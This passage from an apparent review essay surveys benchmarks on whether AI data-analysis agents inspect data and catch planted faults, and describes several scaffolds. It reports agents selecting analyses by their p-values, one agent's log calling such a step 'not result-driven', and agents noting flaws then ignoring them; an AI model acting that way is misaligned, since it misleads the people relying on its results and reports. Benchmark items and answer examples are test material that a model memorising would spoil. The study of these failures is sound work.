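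With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the two personas' average results, measured in standard errors, was 3.8 on the faulty file and 4.5 on the rebuilt one, compared with 4.2 in the original paper. Someone who checked only whether they could reproduce the headline result would have had no reason to suspect the file. The study doesn't report whether any agent remarked on the mismatches, but the logs of those runs would be a good place to look for agents that noticed them without being told to check.

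### How scaffolds forbid, permit or require checks

How often agents inspect data depends heavily on the scaffold, the program around the model. AIDE and ML-Master forbid data exploration, if Au and colleagues describe their prompts correctly. The minimum-wage set-up allowed it and gave the agent a command line to use. Other scaffolds require it.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *VDSAgents*, describe a system in which inspecting the data before modelling is compulsory. It splits the work among five agents, and the program fixes their order. The first defines the problem and evaluates data quality, and the second cleans and explores the data before a third builds models. A fourth evaluates the results. The fifth works alongside the others and produces alternative versions of the dataset, for example with different treatments of missing values and outliers, to see whether the results depend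 on those choices.

After the cleaning stage, VDSAgents runs automatic tests for problems such as missing values, duplicates and lost data. Each test returns its name, whether the data passed, and a message. If a test fails, the system deletes the cleaned table together with the code that made it, and a debugging tool tries to repair the code. By default, the tool makes up to three attempts before the system requests human help or returns to the original plan.

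These tests guarantee that certain checks take place, but those checks can still miss the fault. A test for blank cells would miss the 40 ages recorded as -999. It also wouldn't show whether a repair made sense, since filling every gap with the column's average would remove the blanks as well as a more careful method would.

Another result from Au and colleagues suggests that omissions from a scaffold's prompts strongly affect what agents do. ML-Master's drafting prompt includes an instruction to tune the models' settings, while AIDE's doesn't require tuning. When the researchers added a written instruction to tune, AIDE's scores improved on seven of the nine tasks. ML-Master's scores changed little on most tasks, partly because its prompt already contained that instruction. This experiment tested tuning rather than data checks, and the researchers compared scores instead of counting actions.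 But if one added paragraph can have this much effect, the absence of EDA under a direct ban is not good evidence of a fixed habit in the model.

### When looking first biases a test

Gunsilius and colleagues recorded data inspection because they regard it as a statistical risk. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. If there is no effect and the analyst chose the test in advance, the p-value will be 0.05 or lower 5% of the time. This can stop being true if the analyst chooses the test after looking at the data.

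If a trial measures six unrelated outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, an analyst who always reports the smallest p-value will get one of 0.05 or lower about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). This can happen even when the analyst calculates the p-value correctly and doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

The researchers simulated 100 trials of an invented employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked each agent for "one compelling, defensible finding". The share of usable reports that led with a significant result was 98% for GPT-6-Luna, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. These high rates don't measure the harm done by inspection alone, because the prompt asked the agents to compare outcomes, follow-up dates and groups of participants and then choose what to lead with, which is close to an instruction to search.

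The researchers propose a correction that relies on rerunning the agent. They draw many random parts of the original data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each, which shows where that analysis looks favourable. They then run a fresh agent on some of these samples and record how often it picks the same analysis. The correction uses a ratio:

multiplier = (chance of picking the analysis when its p-value is at or below the reported one) / (overall chance of picking it)

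The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times the multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the agent's choice didn't depend on how favourable the result looked.

In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna first reported a p-value of 0.025. In the reruns it picked the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, which gives a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of reruns was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the result no longer clearly passes the 5% threshold.

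Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the same task. It picked its original analysis in 90.2% of favourable samples and 90.4% of the others, so its multiplier was 1.00. By its own account, it had looked at about 30 results in its first run, and it chose not to lead with the most compelling one. Evidently, seeing the results does not always bias the choice. But the model showed less restraint on another task, where it reported a significant effect in 74% of the simulated trials that had none.

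The warning applies to hypothesis tests, so it gives little support to a ban on exploratory data analysis (EDA) in prediction scaffolds such as AIDE. In Au and colleagues' study, the graders scored each model on a separate test set, so an agent that checks its training table for faults can't inflate that score the way an analyst can inflate the significance of a chosen result.

### Keeping fault checks apart from choosing a result

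Most of an audit doesn't involve the effect under study. An agent can count blank cells and look for duplicate restaurants or negative employee counts without comparing New Jersey with Pennsylvania. If the agent then chooses its analysis based only on what these checks find, that choice should have little or no connection with the p-value, and the multiplier should be close to 1.

Repairing data is riskier than checking it, because there is often more than one reasonable repair. Six of the 410 restaurants closed permanently between the two surveys, and the data record their later employment as zero. Another five have no employment figures for the second survey. An agent that treats the closures as real job losses keeps 391 restaurants with complete figures, while one that drops the closed restaurants keeps 385. Either agent could call its decision data cleaning, but an agent that tries both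 and keeps the one with the smaller p-value is choosing its repair based on the result.

The simplest safeguard is to decide on all the checks and repairs before estimating any effect, and to record them in the log. The same statistical reasoning supports the scoring rule that ignores checks made after the first model fit, because a check prompted by an unwanted result differs from one made beforehand, even if the code is identical.

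Another option is to hide the treatment effect during the audit. Gunsilius and colleagues created realistic data with no effect by shuffling which participants in two real trials were labelled as treated. An evaluator could give the agent a similarly shuffled copy to check and clean, then restore the true assignments once the agent had committed to its repairs. But shuffling hides any fault that affects one group more than the other, such as follow-up records missing mainly from treated patients, so someone would still have to check for such faults separately.

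Splitting the data also works in principle. The agent explores one part, chooses its analysis, and tests it on rows it hasn't seen. Gunsilius and colleagues object that this restricts the agent's flexibility, and with only 410 restaurants it would also leave few for the final test. Their own method avoids the split and treats cleaning decisions as part of the chosen analysis, so it would correct for an agent that kept or dropped the closed restaurants according to the p-value. But it took 3,000 extra runs in this case, and it doesn't fix errors in the data. If unknown ages are recorded as -999 in the full table, the random samples will contain the same values, and the corrected p-value will still be calculated from them.

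An agent's description of a step is a poor guide to its purpose. In the immigration study, GPT-6-Luna ran one regression and then repeated it for the other five welfare outcomes. It described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model", then chose the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. In the reruns, it picked that analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others, a multiplier of 2.42. Labellers should therefore go by what the code computed, and they shouldn't count a step that estimates the effect under study as a fault check.

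## Whether agents notice planted faults nobody mentioned

An analyst can inspect a dataset and still miss something odd in it, and a narrow task may make this more likely. To test this, Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index (BMI) and one day's step count of 1,786 people. They designed the data so that plotting steps against BMI shows a waving gorilla. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differ in their average number of steps, and then say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded.

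The students without hypotheses were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8. This means that the number who found it divided by the number who didn't was 4.8 times as high in their group as in the other. Success rates of 50% and 17% would give about this ratio, but so would 80% and 45%. Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, which would be roughly right only if few students in either group had found it.

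The comparison covers only 33 students. Its p-value was 0.034, and a different outcome for one or two of them would probably have raised it above 0.05. In a second comparison, of 44 students, those with hypotheses were more likely to never start or to give up soon after starting (odds ratio 2.15), though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). If the 33 are the students who kept going, the two groups may have differed in persistence as well as in their instructions.

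The students could test all three hypotheses without plotting the data, and Yanai and Lercher found that those with hypotheses very often didn't plot it. The gorilla is obvious in a plot, so the experiment is mainly evidence about who plots the data. In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) dispute the article's broader claim that having a hypothesis is a liability, though they agree that a bad one is.

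### The gorilla data given to language models

In February 2025, a blogger gave the same data to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported one conversation with each in *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025). Both models received only the open question, which told them to examine the data and say what they noticed, so they did not inspect it unprompted.

Both models made a scatter plot of steps against BMI, but neither mentioned in its first answer that the points formed a picture of a gorilla. ChatGPT did point out, as an audit should, that some people had zero steps, which could mean missing data. After the blogger uploaded an image of the plot, ChatGPT wrote that the points formed an "artistic pattern" and Claude concluded that somebody had generated or heavily processed the data, but neither recognised the gorilla.

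It isn't clear whether the models received their own plots as images. Claude had written code for a dashboard that appeared on the user's screen, so it may have drawn the gorilla without seeing it. If so, its failure to mention the gorilla is weak evidence about whether it could recognise the pattern.

The post may also contain a fault that nobody planted. Its code loads the women's file under the label "male" and the men's file under "female". If the models received that table, every difference between the sexes they reported was reversed, and nothing in the table would have shown the error.

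*OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset* tests OpenAI's data-analysis tool with the open question. The tool plotted the gorilla among several other charts but didn't mention it, and went on to report a significant difference in BMI between men and women. When asked directly about the gorilla in the chart, it interpreted the question figuratively. Both repetitions are anecdotes about old models, and neither post reports a run with the three hypotheses, so they can't show whether a narrow task also makes language models less observant.

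### Plots that contradict what a model expects

Posit, a company that makes data analysis software, built a more systematic test called bluffbench. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes the first version. The model writes code to plot a dataset, receives the plot, and then has to describe what it shows.

In 11 of the tasks, Couch and Altman secretly altered a well-known dataset. One, `mtcars`, lists the horsepower and fuel efficiency of various cars. They replaced each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the table minus its own, so that efficiency appears to rise with power instead of falling. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that efficiency falls as power rises. Each model tried each of the 11 tasks three times, and all three models scored below 10% in the initial results.

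This alteration leaves the most powerful car with a horsepower of zero, which a range check would have revealed. But the models had only a plotting tool, so they couldn't run one. The test measures whether a model reads a plot correctly when asked, not whether it would have chosen to look.

Another 13 tasks used invented data with variable names that suggest an obvious relationship. In one, a plot of exam scores against weekly study hours shows almost no trend, apart from a group of students at 20 to 25 hours with very high scores. The models did better on these tasks, at 50% to 65%, and the published answers to the exam task mention the high-scoring group. Couch and Altman still found the overall rate discouraging, because they would expect a typical data scientist to spot that group more than half the time.

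The models could usually read plots correctly when the labels were neutral. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) gave three models plots with labels such as `x` and `y`. Claude Opus 4.5 described 92% of them correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% and GPT-5.2 100%. In another experiment, a second copy of the model, which couldn't see the conversation and was told to ignore the axis labels, described the altered plots fairly accurately. The main model received these descriptions but usually doubted or ignored them. In one case, the copy correctly described larger diamonds as cheaper, but the main model still reported that price rises with size.

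This failure differs from never opening the age column with the -999s, because the model had the evidence in both words and a picture and reported the opposite.

Scores on the altered datasets rose quickly in the spring of 2026. Posit (2026) lists each model that set a record:

| Model | Released | Correct on altered datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
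| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

Even the 73% may understate what Fable 5 can do, because in almost all of its failures a biology safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Posit warns that the test and articles about it may have been in newer models' training data. Posit later tried the same kind of trick in longer, more realistic sessions and found that it mostly didn't mislead current models, which suggests that the improvement is largely real.

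Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored higher on the tasks with invented data when they ran inside Posit Assistant, Posit's own data-analysis agent, than in the bare test program. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same in both. Posit doesn't know which part of the prompting helped, and it has an interest in its own agent doing well.

### Subtler faults in an ordinary session

Altered trends no longer fooled the best models, so in July 2026 Posit published bluffbench2, a harder test that is closer to normal work. The agent can run code in the statistical language R. The published part of its standing instructions includes a request to prioritise correctness but doesn't mention data faults. The session begins with a few unrelated requests for plots and tables, mixed with the kind of automatic reminders that real scaffolds insert. The user then asks for a plot that happens to reveal a fault.

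The faults include stuck sensors, bad merges, swapped columns and mixed units. In one example, a scatter plot of patient data looks normal except for a few points in a perfectly straight line. These points come from one study site, where somebody filled in the cholesterol values with estimates from a fitted line. An attentive analyst would trace the points to that site and mark the values as missing. The five basic checks would probably miss them, since the cells aren't blank and every value is plausible.

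An agent earns a full point if it mentions the fault in its response to the plotting request. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and the agent earns half a point if it mentions the fault then. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the top score of 16%.

That figure mixes unprompted and prompted catches. An agent would score 16% if it volunteered the fault in 16% of the tasks and never found it when asked, or if it volunteered nothing and found the fault in 32% of the tasks after being asked. The unprompted rate for any of these models is therefore at most 16%. Those agents had also already drawn a plot that reveals the fault, because the user requested it. Without that request, an agent might never draw the plot, though it might find the fault some other way.

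Posit thinks the agents fail mainly because they can't see the fault, not because they see it and keep quiet. Its evidence is that models reliably mention slightly more visible faults. In an earlier version of one scatter plot, the suspicious points formed a denser cluster, and Opus 4.8 consistently caught them. The half points offer another test, because if agents often kept quiet about faults they saw, the follow-up question should get them to mention many of those faults.

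But trouble reading plots only partly explains why an agent that can run code would miss the fault. A few lines of R would show that one site's cholesterol values fall exactly on a line. An agent that relies on the plot alone has also failed to check the data, and the score doesn't distinguish that failure from misreading the plot.

### Fitted lines and missed faults

In Posit's bluffbench2, the agents sometimes added a fitted line with an uncertainty band to a plot without being asked. They noticed the fault much less often in those plots. Posit considers it bad practice to add a modelled result before looking at the data, because it makes the data harder to see.

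A trend line might do harm because it gives the agent a trend to describe. In the cholesterol example, it could also partly cover the points that somebody had planted in a line. The students in the gorilla experiment may have had a similar problem, because they could answer their statistical question without studying the points.

The agents chose when to add a line, though, so the comparison doesn't show that the line caused the misses. Straight-line fits mostly appear on scatter plots. If the faults in scatter plots are fainter than those in other charts, agents would miss more of them with or without a line. Weaker models might also add lines more often. An experiment could settle this by giving the same model the same plot many times, with a line in a random half of the runs.

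Even then, the result would concern only a line on a chart. The effect of modelling first could be larger or smaller for an agent that trains a decision tree before plotting anything.

### RADAR: noticing inferred from the answer

A test can also score noticing without reading a word of what the agent wrote about the data. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, planted faults that change the answer to a question, then checked whether the model's answer was right. They used five types of fault:

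- missing data
- bad values, such as -1, 9999 or "TEST"
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another
- inconsistent logic, such as a trip that ends before it starts.

Twelve data scientists supplied real tables that they had already cleaned, with questions about them. For each question, a team of experts wrote programs that plant the faults. Each program produces both a faulty table and a correctly repaired one, and another program computes the right answer from the repaired table. The faults affect no more than 10% of the rows, and the programs place them where a straightforward calculation on the faulty table will fail or give a wrong result. Gu and colleagues varied the size of the tables to get 2,980 pairs of tables and questions from 53 tasks.

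One of their questions asks for the average taxi fare per mile. Suppose a table has three rides, costing $18.50 for 5.3 miles, $25.00 for 8.2 miles and $28.75 for 7.0 miles. The average of the three rates is $3.55. If the program changes the last fare to -1, a model that doesn't notice will answer $2.13. Nothing else in the table reveals the original fare, so the correct repair is to drop that ride, and the expected answer is $3.27.

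Models in RADAR are prompted to deal with faults. The system prompt lists all five types of fault, gives examples that include -1 and 9999, and instructs the model to repair the flawed data or discard the row. It does not specify whether a particular table contains faults, or which ones.

Gu and colleagues ran the models with and without a Python tool. These are some of the results with Python, as percentages of correct answers on a subset of 313 pairs:

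| Model | Clean tables | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |

o4-mini's score fell from 100% on clean tables to 41.1% on tables with inconsistent logic, which is the 59% drop the paper highlights. Its score fell less on the other faults. The results for bad values are perhaps more surprising, because the prompt had named -1 and 9999 as examples and the two best models still answered only 54.7% of the questions on tables with bad values correctly.

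In some of these failures, the model probably noticed the fault but didn't make the right repair. With Python, o4-mini answered 67.6% of the questions correctly when the right repair was to delete rows, and 44.8% when it had to work out the right value from other cells. A model that notices a missing BMI and deletes the patient's row has caught the fault by most standards, but it gets no credit if the answer key expects it to calculate the BMI from height and weight.

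A correct answer can also wrongly suggest that a model noticed the fault. Gu and colleagues read some of the runs and found that code let models apply generic routines, such as dropping every incomplete row, without necessarily identifying the problem. This is easy in the Python version of the task, where every cell arrives as text and a model has to convert the columns before calculating. A common pandas option turns entries such as "TEST" into blanks, which an average then skips. The model gets the right answer but may never have detected "TEST", whereas a -1 would survive the conversion and distort the average.

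Because of these two errors, RADAR's scores could overstate or understate how often agents notice faults. The scores are also old, since the models in the table above date from early 2025. The best score on bluffbench's altered datasets rose from 12% to 73% in nine months, so current models may do much better.

### TrustDABench: questions the data can no longer answer

In a more recent test, the right response is for the agent to stop. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions from two existing sets of data-analysis tasks and damaged the files so that no reliable answer was left. Five of their seven methods remove something the answer depends on, such as a column, a file or the values in certain cells. The other two create a conflict, either by giving two different values for the same fact or by giving two different columns the same heading.

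Ten human experts reviewed the damaged tasks before the agents were tested, and the researchers kept about 86% of them. The agents could run Python and Bash code. An LLM judge read the question, the reason it had become unanswerable, and the agent's final answer. An agent got a full point for refusing or asking for clarification if it gave the right reason and no concrete result, and half a point for recognising the problem but answering anyway.

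GPT-5.5 had the highest average score of the eight models, at 24.21%. Qwen3.7-Max came second with 14.92%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13.58%. These scores understate how often the agents noticed faults, because an agent that states the problem and then guesses gets only half points. If half points also count as catches, GPT-5.5 caught 33% of the faults in one set of tasks and 30% in the other.

Scores depended heavily on the type of fault. The eight models averaged 16.49% when something was missing and 0.46% when the data conflicted, and none scored above 1.54% on conflicts.

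One likely reason is that missing inputs tend to cause errors, which the agent has to deal with. Code that uses a deleted column, for example, stops running. But if the data contains two salaries for the same employee, the code uses one of them or averages both without an error. Repeated headings can also go unflagged. If a CSV file has two columns called `price`, pandas renames the second one `price.1` and loads the file. An agent that notices the new name could check where it came from, but nothing forces it to.

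Shi and colleagues examined the failures in one of the two sets of tasks and found that in 74.8% of them, the agent gave an unsupported answer with no sign that anything was wrong. The other failures included runs where the agent recognised the problem but overrode it, and runs that ended without a usable answer. In the research runs that Fei and colleagues examined, by contrast, agents usually wrote down a critical flaw and then ignored it. The difference may come from the length and type of the work, since an agent has many more occasions to comment on what it is doing during a research project than when answering a single question about a spreadsheet.

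The benchmark also includes 12 changes that leave the question answerable, such as shuffling the rows or converting units. One of them adds records explicitly labelled as not being observations. This change reduced every model's accuracy more than any of the others did. It resembles a planted fault, except that a model could identify the rows to exclude by reading their labels.

### What the tests recorded about inspection and false alarms

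None of the four benchmarks reports how often agents inspected the data before answering.

| Test | Tools | What the score depends on | What the researchers drew from the runs | Control for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bluffbench | Plotting only | Description of the plot | Examples of what models claimed to see | Plots with neutral labels |
| bluffbench2 | R code | Mention of the fault | Whether the agent added a fitted line | No reported count |
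| RADAR | Python or none | Exact final answer | Examples of how models handled faults | Clean tables |
| TrustDABench | Python and Bash | Refusal with the right reason | The stage at which runs failed | Changes that leave the question answerable |

An agent that checked a table thoroughly but missed the fault gets the same score as one that never looked. Telling the two apart requires logs of what each agent did, and some of these exist. Couch and Altman published the full transcripts for bluffbench, but its models had no tool for checking data. The R sessions from bluffbench2 would be more useful, because agents there could have grouped the cholesterol values by site, and a scorer could count how many did.

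The controls for false alarms are indirect. On bluffbench's neutral plots, a model loses marks for describing a pattern that isn't there. RADAR's clean tables come with the same warning about five types of fault, and a model that deletes valid rows from them will often get the answer wrong. With Python, o4-mini scored 100% on the clean tables, so it made no unnecessary repairs that changed an answer, but it could still have reported faults that didn't exist.

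The lack of a count is a larger problem for bluffbench2, because agents score by mentioning the fault. With top scores of 16%, a few lucky mentions would affect the results. Clean copies of the same sessions would show how common such mentions are.

TrustDABench comes closest to showing a trade-off. GPT-5.5 was the best model at refusing unanswerable questions, but only sixth of eight at keeping its answers right after harmless changes. It failed 13.23% of the altered versions of questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 9.10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of those failures could be needless refusals, which would mean GPT-5.5 catches more faults partly because it is quicker to object. They could also be ordinary mistakes in reading a rearranged table. We could tell by counting how many of the failures were refusals.

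## How much hints and required checks change what agents find

An agent that misses a fault may be unable to recognise it, or it may not have been told to look. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, introduces DiscRun-Bench (2026), a test designed to distinguish between these explanations. It gives agents the same data with and without a hint, and it scores the data they produce separately from the warnings they give.

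### The same data with and without a hint

DiscRun-Bench has ten families of tasks, each with its own data, such as river-flow measurements, business loans or the past membership of the S&P 500 share index. The agent must turn raw files into an analysis-ready table and fill in some written answers. The hazards include unconverted units, a source that silently drops out, and a list of companies that omits those that failed. Each family has a bare version, which names no hazard, and two or three other versions, most of which hint at one, for a total of 33 versions.

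One program compares the agent's data with reference values, and another looks for signs that the agent dealt with each hazard, mainly by searching its written answers for key phrases. To pass, the agent needs both correct data and the right warnings. An agent with only one of the two gets a partial pass.

The bare versions measure how often an agent mentions hazards not named in the prompt after a general request to prepare the data. They don't measure unprompted auditing, because even the most general prompt includes the instruction to "clean and prepare this data for analysis", and the prompts also list the answer fields the agent must fill in.

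Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70% of the 23 hinted versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 57%, GPT-4o-mini passed 9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed none. Sonnet also passed seven of the ten bare versions when it had the same kind of prompt and files, and Haiku passed five. The results table therefore doesn't support Chen and Arifuzzaman's claim that Sonnet's 70% is well above its pass rate on the matching bare versions. The comparison doesn't show that hints were useless either, because the table covers only one run per version and the hinted versions have their own pass criteria.

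Hints sometimes saved effort. On the loan data, Sonnet took 19 steps to partially pass the version without hints, but passed two versions with hints in 11 and 16 steps. Extra documentation helped less reliably. On a task that combines two sources of development statistics, Sonnet passed with only the raw files but hit the step limit when it also had notes and code dictionaries to read.

The two Claude models caught some hazards much more often than others. Sonnet missed none of 19 unit conversions and Haiku missed one of 19. When the documentation described a different format from the actual files, Sonnet missed 18 of 19 cases and Haiku missed all 18.

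This may not show a general strength with units or a general weakness in comparing data with documentation, because each of these hazards is among the main ones in only one family. The unit problem belongs to a climate family that includes GHCN-Daily, a widely used weather archive that stores temperatures in tenths of a degree. That convention probably appears many times in models' training data. The documentation mismatch belongs to the river-flow family, where some runs supplied only the raw data files, so the agent may have had no documentation to compare them with.

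### Adding a planning stage

Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Haiku in a loop with four stages:

1. **Plan.** The model reads the task text and writes a short guide with the goals, the files likely to matter and the topics the answer should cover.
2. **Run.** The ordinary agent does the task with this guide in its standing instructions. It may overrule the guide if the data contradict it.
3. **Verify.** The model reviews the submitted answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
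4. **Resolve.** If the answer fails, the agent tries again with corrections, or the loop passes the task to a human.

They compared Haiku with and without the loop on 39 combinations of task and prompt, with three runs of each.

| Measure | Haiku alone | Haiku in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unnamed hazards it warned about | 0.571 | 0.739 |
| Share of hazards required for a pass it warned about | 0.759 | 0.934 |
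| Overall warning rate | 0.738 | 0.898 |
| Mean task score | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The overall rate is based on unnamed hazards for the bare versions and required hazards for the hinted ones. It rose on 16 combinations, stayed about the same on 19 and fell on 3. Sonnet, a larger model, reached 0.852 without the loop.

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silence about data problems is substantially an elicitation problem, meaning the model could have warned of them if its instructions had prompted it to. The result for unnamed hazards partly supports this. The loop cut the share of these hazards that Haiku failed to mention by about two-fifths, from 42.9% to 26.1%, without anyone telling the agent what was wrong.

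It isn't clear how much of this came from more checking. The planning stage reads the task text but not the data, so it can't have found any faults itself. Its list of topics may have led the agent to check more, or only to write down things it would have noticed anyway. The scores are based only on the delivered data and answers, so finding out would require counting the checks in the run records.

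The researchers broke down the 0.181 rise in the mean task score. They attribute 0.103 to planning, 0.087 to more tolerant handling of the agent's answers, and only 0.011 to the retry after verification. Combinations that got worse lowered the total by 0.019. In 22 of 147 runs without the loop (15%), Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer, and the scoring program rejected it. The loop accepts such answers. Because the researchers could re-score only about 30% of the affected runs, they estimate that this formatting problem accounts for between 14% and 71% of the score gain.

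Formatting may have inflated the gain in warnings too. If the scoring program found no warnings in the wrapped answers, which made up 15% of the runs, and those answers were otherwise as good as the rest, fixing the format alone would raise the overall warning rate from 0.738 to about 0.87. Planning would then account for little of the gain. The saved outputs aren't enough to calculate the real figure.

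Searching for key phrases is also a crude way to detect a warning. In one task, GPT-4o-mini copied terms from the documentation into its explanation without applying them in its code. The loop's prompts share some vocabulary with a few task families, but the gain was still at least 0.125 when the researchers left those families out. A more serious problem is that the scores don't count false alarms, which the loop may also have increased.

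The loop didn't help the two weaker models tested. Flash-Lite stopped after about two steps without the loop and drifted off task with it, while GPT-4o-mini ran out of context space for its accumulated tool outputs. The researchers didn't test the loop on Sonnet. The evidence that agents stay silent largely because they aren't asked therefore comes only from Haiku 4.5, and even for that model it only partly establishes the claim.

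### When hints help and when they backfire

A warning had a much clearer effect in *ArrivalBench* (2026), which tests data pipelines that agents write. The researchers added one paragraph to warn agents that data may arrive late, twice or out of order, or be replayed. The rate of silent failures fell from 16.7% to zero for Claude Opus 5 and from 7.0% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the true rate with the warning could be as high as 7.5%.

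Agents given the warning usually declared a primary key in their code, which is a column or set of columns in which the database rejects repeated values. Such rules blocked data 71 times with the warning and 17 times without it, so more faults stopped the program instead of corrupting its results. The models were therefore able to guard against the problem. But the warning almost named the faults, and a general instruction to check the data might not work as well.

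A hint can also discourage checking. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) includes a difficult database question on which models looked at a sample of the data in only 15 of 480 runs. They answered correctly in 14 of those 15, compared with an average of about 19% across all runs. Stronger models may have sampled more often, so the difference doesn't prove that sampling helped. When the researchers added hints, including one about the database's structure, the models stopped sampling. The average rose only to 24%, and the model that was best overall did worse than before. The models may have relied on the description of the structure instead of sampling the data.

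Agents occasionally report a fault without any hint. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents running in Claude and Codex independently flagged the same training row as probably mislabelled and declined to fit it. A human reviewer later confirmed the error. Both agents listed the row among the cases they didn't expect to get right, so they probably noticed it because their programs kept failing on it. If so, they found the error through modelling rather than by auditing the data, and one row isn't enough to estimate how often agents catch such errors.

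### Checking compared with trying again

Telling an agent to verify a result usually also gives it another attempt at the task. *When Tools Silently Lie*, which corrupts tool outputs but leaves the datasets intact, tries to separate the effects of the two. In one task, the table shows that Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the agent receives "Store A" with the same amount. A range check can't catch the error because $450,000 is the correct amount, so the agent has to go back to the rows.

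Each task has a clean run and a corrupted run. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 118 tasks under four procedures:

| Procedure | What the agent does | Correct in corrupted runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Solves the task once | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Ordinary retry | Solves it again without seeing its first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification | Receives its first answer as an untrusted claim and checks it against the source | 90% | 34 seconds |
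| Verification with a checklist | Does the same, with a list of things to check in both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

The checklist covers points such as valid ranges, units, filters and column meanings. On these figures, telling the agent to verify its answer worked no better than letting it start again.

That result depends on the experiment's design. The researchers corrupted only the first suitable tool output, so a second attempt could get correct data even if the agent suspected nothing. The automatic scorer may also have underrated verification. When people re-scored 20 of the tasks, the success rate for verification without the checklist rose from 80% to 100%, matching the ordinary retry.

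In a controlled experiment on 24 tasks from public tables, the agent's success on a second attempt depended mostly on whether the tool returned correct data that time. The agent either reviewed its work with its first, misleading transcript in view or retried from scratch. When the tool returned correct data, retries succeeded in 48 of 48 cases and reviews in 47. When every relevant value stayed corrupted, retries and reviews each failed in all 48 cases.

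The researchers also ran 1,572 trials in which later outputs could be corrupt too. In 101 of them, the agent checked further and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101, the follow-up checks had returned only corrupt evidence, so those errors don't show carelessness.

Reloading a dataset does not remove its faults. If a patient table records 40 unknown ages as -999, they will still be -999 each time an agent loads it. A retry might lead the agent to examine a different column or read the codebook, but repeating the same calculation would only repeat the error. A required check therefore needs to specify other evidence to consult.

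Agents also notice explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they treated explicit tool errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% may reflect a habit of reporting problems. Similarly, all five agents in *AgentCheck* did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, and the strongest scored only 29 out of 40 on these cases.

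### What agents find when told to look

Some studies measure only ability on request. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DCA-Bench*, collected 221 real problems from eight dataset platforms, including Kaggle and Hugging Face. In one, the README file described 194 stories but the data contained 190. The models always knew that they were looking for problems, and the researchers varied how much else they knew. These are the percentages they found:

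| Model | No hint | General description of the problem | Names of the files added | Part of the context added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4 | 10.9 | 27.2 | 34.8 | 67.4 |

When also given reference material on dataset curation, DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.3% at the highest hint level. Telling the DeepSeek models which files to open made no difference to their scores, so they apparently had more trouble knowing what to look for than where to look. However, the fullest hint gives away part of the answer, so the scores in the last column partly measure whether a model can confirm a problem already described to it. None of the scoring criteria counts false alarms.

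These models are old, so the 30% is best treated as a historical result. It shows that a general request to find problems was far from enough for those models.

Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, planted three errors in each of three Kaggle datasets, then told the agent that the data contained errors and asked it to repair them. The prompt gave examples of errors, such as impossible negative values and strange drift. The agent could submit each repaired version for a score from a fixed model on clean test data. The researchers ran GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash six times in each experiment.

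The agents began by checking the data. In one printed example, o3-mini's first script computes summary statistics, counts missing values and looks for negative amounts, which covers three of the five basic checks. But the agents rarely went further and missed faults visible only across many rows.

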